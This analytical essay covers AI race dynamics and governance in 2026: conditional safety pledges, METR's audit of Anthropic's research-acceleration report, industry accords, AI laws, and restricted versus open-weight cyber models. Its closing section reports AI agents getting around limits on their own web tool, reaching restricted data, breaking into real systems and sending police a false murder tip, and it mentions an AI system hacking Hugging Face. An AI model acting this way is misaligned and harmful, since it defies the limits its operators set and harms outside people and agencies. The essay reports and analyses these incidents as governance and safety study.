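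*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which companies do not hold back, however bad the possible disaster. If a rival will race anyway, and a disaster would be just as likely and just as bad whoever caused it, then the size of the disaster does not affect whether a company is better off winning or losing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that racing is the best response to a rival's racing. It argues that rushing increases the danger to the racer itself, that winning may be worth less than people assume, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If one more racing developer adds almost no risk, restraint achieves little, but if it adds a lot, a company can have selfish reasons to slow down.

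Companies sometimes hold back. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But OpenAI was under unusual pressure because one of its AI systems had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so the halt is weak evidence of what a company would do without outside scrutiny.

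### Pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

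The public announcement is valuable because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used the exception. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because the more dangerous the rival's model is, the less a second dangerous model adds to the total and the easier the condition is to meet. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the condition is met.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about the level of assurance OpenAI must reach.

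Anthropic began with a stricter promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. In October 2024 Anthropic described the required safeguards in less detail but kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

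The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the policy's third version and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

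Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers can differ widely from its own promises. If AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development, alignment tests and public risk reports that outsiders review.

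An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what rivals do. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
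| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In such cases Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", a reassurance it added in April. The first promise also requires little more than self-interest would produce in the race model, where a leader with a large enough lead chooses full safety even without a promise. Real companies may be less careful than the model's leader, so the promise could still help.

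OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's appendix requires it to raise its own when rivals are careful or when it has a large enough lead to do so. Anthropic's arrangement gives rivals a better reason to be careful, since their precautions could oblige Anthropic to take more too. But it works only if each company can see what the others do, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which case applies.

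### Is a conditional pledge worth having?

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

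A conditional promise has another advantage that the race model leaves out, which is credibility. Rivals will ignore a demanding promise if everyone expects the company to abandon it at the last moment, but they might respond to a less demanding one that they believe.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. It also raises the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing requires a sacrifice. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any such sacrifice.

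The new commitments are just as easy to withdraw. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects much of the board. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. To reassure competitors, a company could promise several months' notice before weakening its pledge.

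The displacement argument is strongest for a company whose rivals can match its model within weeks. It is weaker for one that leads by a wide margin, or whose pause would help persuade governments to act. The most important number is how much of a pausing developer's work others would take over, and both sides are guessing at it because nobody has measured it.

### METR checks a risk report

A threshold protects people only if someone can tell when a company has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so a ninefold gain per year, for example, would become an 81-fold gain.

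In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In a fuller, private version, Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

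METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement accurately described its best guess, but it understated the acceleration because it did not indicate that the true figure might be above the threshold.

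METR also made its own estimate, using internal data that Anthropic provided between 12 August and 29 October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is not comparable with the August figure, because it compares two periods rather than research with and without AI help. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. One of its inputs was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

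Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This reason has some support from the race model, in which information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The argument also suits a company that would rather not publish, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

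The terms were still better than those of a METR review published two weeks earlier. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk staff (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

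In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

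METR's outside review found a weakness in the report, and Anthropic changed its public position within days. Nobody has shown that the review caused the change, and securities law also gives a company about to sell shares reasons to be frank. METR had access only because Anthropic granted it, whereas inspectors from the nuclear industry's INPO visited every plant.

Anthropic had revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that AI-driven gains would count only if overall progress was speeding up. Anthropic explained that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable given the spread in METR's estimates. Even so, a limit constrains a company less if the company can redefine it as it gets close.

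### Promises that several companies make together

If all the leading developers slow down together, none loses ground to the others. Three proposals from autumn 2026 involve collective promises of this kind, although only one would limit how capable a model may become.

The White House accord of 29 September came first. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed it with President Trump. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a committee of its board evaluate the results. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

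The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to the following deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over its models' safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say when it will introduce technical safety controls |
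| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023, because the test is whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the audit itself has no deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a weak control works as intended. The chemical industry's experience is discouraging, since researchers found no effect when Responsible Care brought in auditors to check management systems.

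Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no way of enforcing it. The companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. Trump also said the contest with China has no "second place". In the race model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the level at which a developer that is only narrowly ahead takes the least care.

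The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had joined the White House accord and Microsoft had not, so neither agreement covers all of the large American developers.

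OpenAI's proposal goes further than either agreement. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower value means better predictions. Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI to an agreed standard.

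On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which labs could relax as safety techniques improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

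Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss misses what models learn in the second stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and write code. Second, developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

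Kaplan's examples make the first objection convincing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and its o3 about 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. METR found the last of these very hard to measure, even with access to internal data.

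Compliance would be difficult to check with either set of measures. Each company calculates loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not their levels. A shared limit would need a shared test and an outside party to run it. Competitors outside the agreement could also continue, and a limit strict enough to matter would give them time to catch up.

### What the law adds

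Three laws now make parts of these promises legally binding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, while the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models more broadly.

| Law | Whom it covers | Largest fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties only for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026, with no fine publicly known |
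| RAISE Act | Large developers of similarly powerful models that operate in New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has used it |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra safety duties for the most powerful | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulators have had the power to fine since August 2026, with no fine publicly known |

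California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for violations. New York requires similar frameworks but allows 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

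The American fines are small for these companies. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million, which is closer to the cost of a delayed release. The state fines alone therefore add little to L in the condition g < p·L, although a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive customers away.

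Developers can also keep their voluntary promises apart from the ones the law enforces. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including requirements under SB 53. OpenAI covers legal duties, such as those under the EU's act, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. This is a sensible way to keep a legal document precise, but it may also mean that a company could break its more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

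The federal government has tried to weaken the state laws without replacing them with federal duties on developers. A budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Duball reports that Congress was still at an impasse in September 2026, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made an earlier set of proposals obsolete.

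Anyone harmed by a company's AI may be able to sue for damages, even if no AI law covers the company. Duball describes a class action that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law, and rely on SB 53 to argue that it can't excuse itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. If the court agrees, companies will have a stronger reason to supervise their agents closely, whether or not their competitors do. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its listing documents, partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

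Legal damages could solve part of the free-rider problem by making a careless company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. They work best when the victim is known, the cause can be traced and the company can afford to pay, as with a hack. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the company responsible is worth $100 billion, a lawsuit could recover at most a tenth of the damage, so the company has less reason to prevent the disaster than if it had to pay in full.

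## Restricting the strongest models while others release theirs openly

A developer can also keep a dangerous ability from most people without delaying the model that has it. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all customers and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. OpenAI vets security researchers under a similar two-tier system, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

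### What the restrictions stop and whom they slow down

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that sort requests into safe and risky ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing exploits or penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). An older model then answers the request, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. An anonymous attacker still gets some help, but from a weaker model. An organisation approved for Mythos has told Anthropic who it is and could lose its access, so it has more reason to avoid misusing the model.

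Anthropic also sells some of Mythos's capabilities without giving customers direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask the underlying model to write an exploit.

The restrictions also catch honest users, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and that a classifier stops 95 of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop about 10,000 harmless sessions, or roughly 99% of all the sessions it stopped. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the first version's safeguards were set conservatively, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and sometimes caught harmless requests.

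Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but this can't be confirmed from the number of blocks, which would fall whether the classifiers had become more accurate or just more lenient.

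Anthropic's own test results show some of the drawbacks of restricting a model. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, although the two have identical weights. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) attributes the loss to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests was on the older fallback model. The safeguards kept those attackers away from the stronger model, but the fallback model still needs good protection.

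Restricted access also lets a few companies choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, the first model in the series. By June, about 200 had been accepted or were joining. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. If that means 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

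### How far open-weight models trail

Restrictions on Mythos protect people only to the extent that Mythos is better than what an attacker can get elsewhere. The main alternative is an open-weight model. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's estimates of how many months such models trail the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap for cybersecurity alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and The Decoder describes a similar study by Lyptus Research. The newest estimate for cybersecurity, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index.

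| Source of the estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, then checks when closed models first reached the level of the best open one. These numbers are imprecise. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges (148–159 and 155–166) overlap.

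AISI compared models on 70 short security tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders, unlike well-protected real networks.

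AISI had found a lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025, so its own measurements suggest that open models are catching up in cybersecurity. Barry's later estimate comes from different tests and a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

An average lag may also be a poor guide to when open models will catch up after a closed model makes a sudden leap. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index that mostly measures how well models build exploits. If open models stayed six or seven months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after its announcement. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months.

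An open model with some of the same abilities came much sooner. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that it too could build complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and researchers at Epoch AI also found strong hacking skills in GLM-5.3.

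### What a six-month lag means

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If open models follow the same path some months later, then

open model's task length ÷ closed model's task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

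With a lag of six months, the exponent is −6 ÷ 3.6, or about −1.67, so the ratio is 0.31. When the best closed model can manage a 24-hour task, the best open one can manage about seven and a half hours. The ratio is 0.46 for a four-month lag and 0.26 for a seven-month lag. Lyptus Research measured hacking tasks specifically and found a longer doubling time of 5.7 months. It also estimates the lag at 5.7 months, so the open model's task length would be half the closed model's.

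The faster AI improves, the further behind an open model looks at any given moment, but defenders get no extra time. Six months later, the closed model in the example can do 76-hour tasks, and the open model can do the 24-hour tasks that the closed model could do before. If those tasks include breaking into a hospital's network, the hospital has had six months to prepare, and the closed model's new lead doesn't protect it.

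### A model that is good enough

An attacker needs a model that can find and use one flaw in the chosen target, and a model far weaker than the best may be able to do that. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published flaws its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Pogorelec, and the company's second-tier model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Both are recent closed models, so the gap between Mythos 5.2 and an open model may be larger.

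A weaker model can also make up for failures by trying again. If it succeeds in one run in ten, and the runs are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs. AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network costs $46, so 20 would cost $920. But the runs may all fail at the same point, as GLM-5.2's tended to in AISI's test, and each failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders.

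Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Mozilla's Firefox browser. They gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and asked it to attack the current version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. The attacker could then read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page.

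These attacks cost more to develop than to repeat, and the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed there. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed against Chrome. A well-defended target can therefore withstand attacks by open models for a while, but an attacker with many possible targets can choose another.

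### Safeguards that users can ignore

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, filter them and ban people who misuse it. It can't do any of this once someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so a mistake in an open release is permanent.

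Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested safety controls and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that it also added systems to screen requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is long enough to warn defenders and fix a few urgent flaws, but much too short for most organisations to secure their systems.

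GLM-5.3's safeguards did little even before anyone removed them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them 64–100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Ament and colleagues had no requests refused during their work on browsers, although they used commercial providers, including Z.ai itself. Better screening by those providers would stop some careless attackers, but anyone it stopped could run the model on rented or private machines.

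### Why companies use open models anyway

Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, The Record reports. They called the trend a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. They add that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The figure covers open models from every country, so it indicates large demand for open models but not how much of that demand is for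 Chinese ones.

Low prices are a large part of the appeal of open models. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro on security tasks that both models always solved. Competition from open models also pushes closed developers to charge less.

Companies can run an open model without sending their data to its developer, and nobody can take it away from them. Losing access to a model became a practical concern in the summer of 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital that had built its defences on either model would have had to find a substitute. Fable 5 became available again in July, according to paddo.

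Open release also lets outsiders examine a model closely, and AISI notes that some safety research requires the weights. Outside testing can lead to fixes. Ament and colleagues' attacks on the latest Firefox versions used a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the team reported it.

Z.ai argues that small security teams and developers of open-source software should also have strong defensive tools, instead of depending on a few closed companies. The argument has some force because Anthropic's programme reaches so few of the organisations that need it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's system broke in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies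 that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

None of these benefits requires a company to release its most dangerous hacking model immediately. Most would remain after a delay of some months, because companies use open models mainly for price, privacy and control. The delay would harm small defenders more, since they would have weaker tools than the approved organisations in the meantime.

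### Did defenders use the time?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that there is little point in debating restrictions on Mythos when open models have come so close to it. AISI sees open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar ones. How much this time helps depends on how many fixes reach users before it runs out.

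Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws an attacker could use, fix half of those, and get 70% of users to install each fix. This removes 28% of the original exposure (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7). A model that found every flaw would raise that to 35%, while fixing 90% of the known flaws instead of half would raise it to about 50%. These shares are invented, but Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck, and the blog jyn.dev argues that the hard part left is getting fixes deployed.

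Firefox provides the best evidence that early access can lead to fixes in time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Those fixes came about four months before GLM-5.3 was released. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can at last "win, decisively".

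Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results to the team's much better techniques for directing AI models as well as to the restricted model. In February, Anthropic had already found 22 Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6, a model on general sale, and Mozilla sent users the fixes in Firefox 148. Nobody knows how many of the flaws fixed in April an attacker would have found by autumn.

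Mozilla's claim of victory also looks premature. GLM-5.3 broke into every Firefox version that Ament and colleagues tried that autumn, months after the burst of repairs. Firefox now updates every week, but an attacker who needs two days to turn a newly published fix into an exploit could have up to five days to use the exploit before the fix ships. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shipping them faster.

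A head start on one model doesn't last, because the next model finds flaws that the previous one missed. A Mozilla engineer, Brian Grinstead, told Anthropic that each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1. By restricting each new model, developers could therefore keep defenders several months ahead of attackers as the technology advances. That lead is a better argument for restrictions than the hope of permanently keeping attackers from being able to find these flaws, though it helps only defenders who have access to the models.

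Firefox is also close to a best case, with paid engineers and a way to send updates straight to users. Most projects have neither, and few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger are marked as fixed. In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund for organisations that secure open-source software. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can find flaws and draft patches, but overworked volunteers still have to review and release the patches.

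## Agents that break rules their operators accept

Vetting customers helps keep strangers from misusing a strong model, but a model can also break rules while its own developer is using it. Anthropic's training crawler fully obeyed a total ban in the Duke study of robots.txt. Yet Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude had done to other people's websites that Anthropic had not intended.

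In each case, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction, or got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't judge most of the cases for themselves.

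Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic does not want Claude to do this. But developers also train agents to finish difficult tasks, and an agent that has learned not to give up may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around.

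### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating it might have information about a murder listed there, and sent it. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it went no further.

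Philadelphia police first learned of Claude's false homicide tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them about it, 81 days after Claude had sent it. They then found the tip in the website's records. Their statement began, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators." Authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

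The tip doesn't fit Anthropic's description of persistence very well, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that a restriction was blocking Claude. The design of the exercise is a better explanation. Nobody at Anthropic chose to mislead the police, but somebody chose to run the exercise on the open internet, where an agent that acts out invented tasks on random pages will eventually reach a form where an invented answer can do harm.

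### What Anthropic's reputation did

No human decided to send the tip, so fear of losing customers could have prevented it only by making Anthropic train and supervise the model more carefully, and the care Anthropic took did not prevent it.

Reputation probably had more effect afterwards. Anthropic found the October cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July (Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*). The company notified each agency involved, briefed the White House, published its findings and began to change its training. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), and says access will stay off until it is confident that it can control its agents. Without that access, it is harder to find out how an agent behaves on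 the real web.

Anthropic was under other pressures too. In July it had disclosed three more serious incidents, in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training and testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, staff noticed transcripts (records of what a model did) that the company's first search had missed, and found a fourth incident. The coming share sale also gave Anthropic legal reasons to be open.

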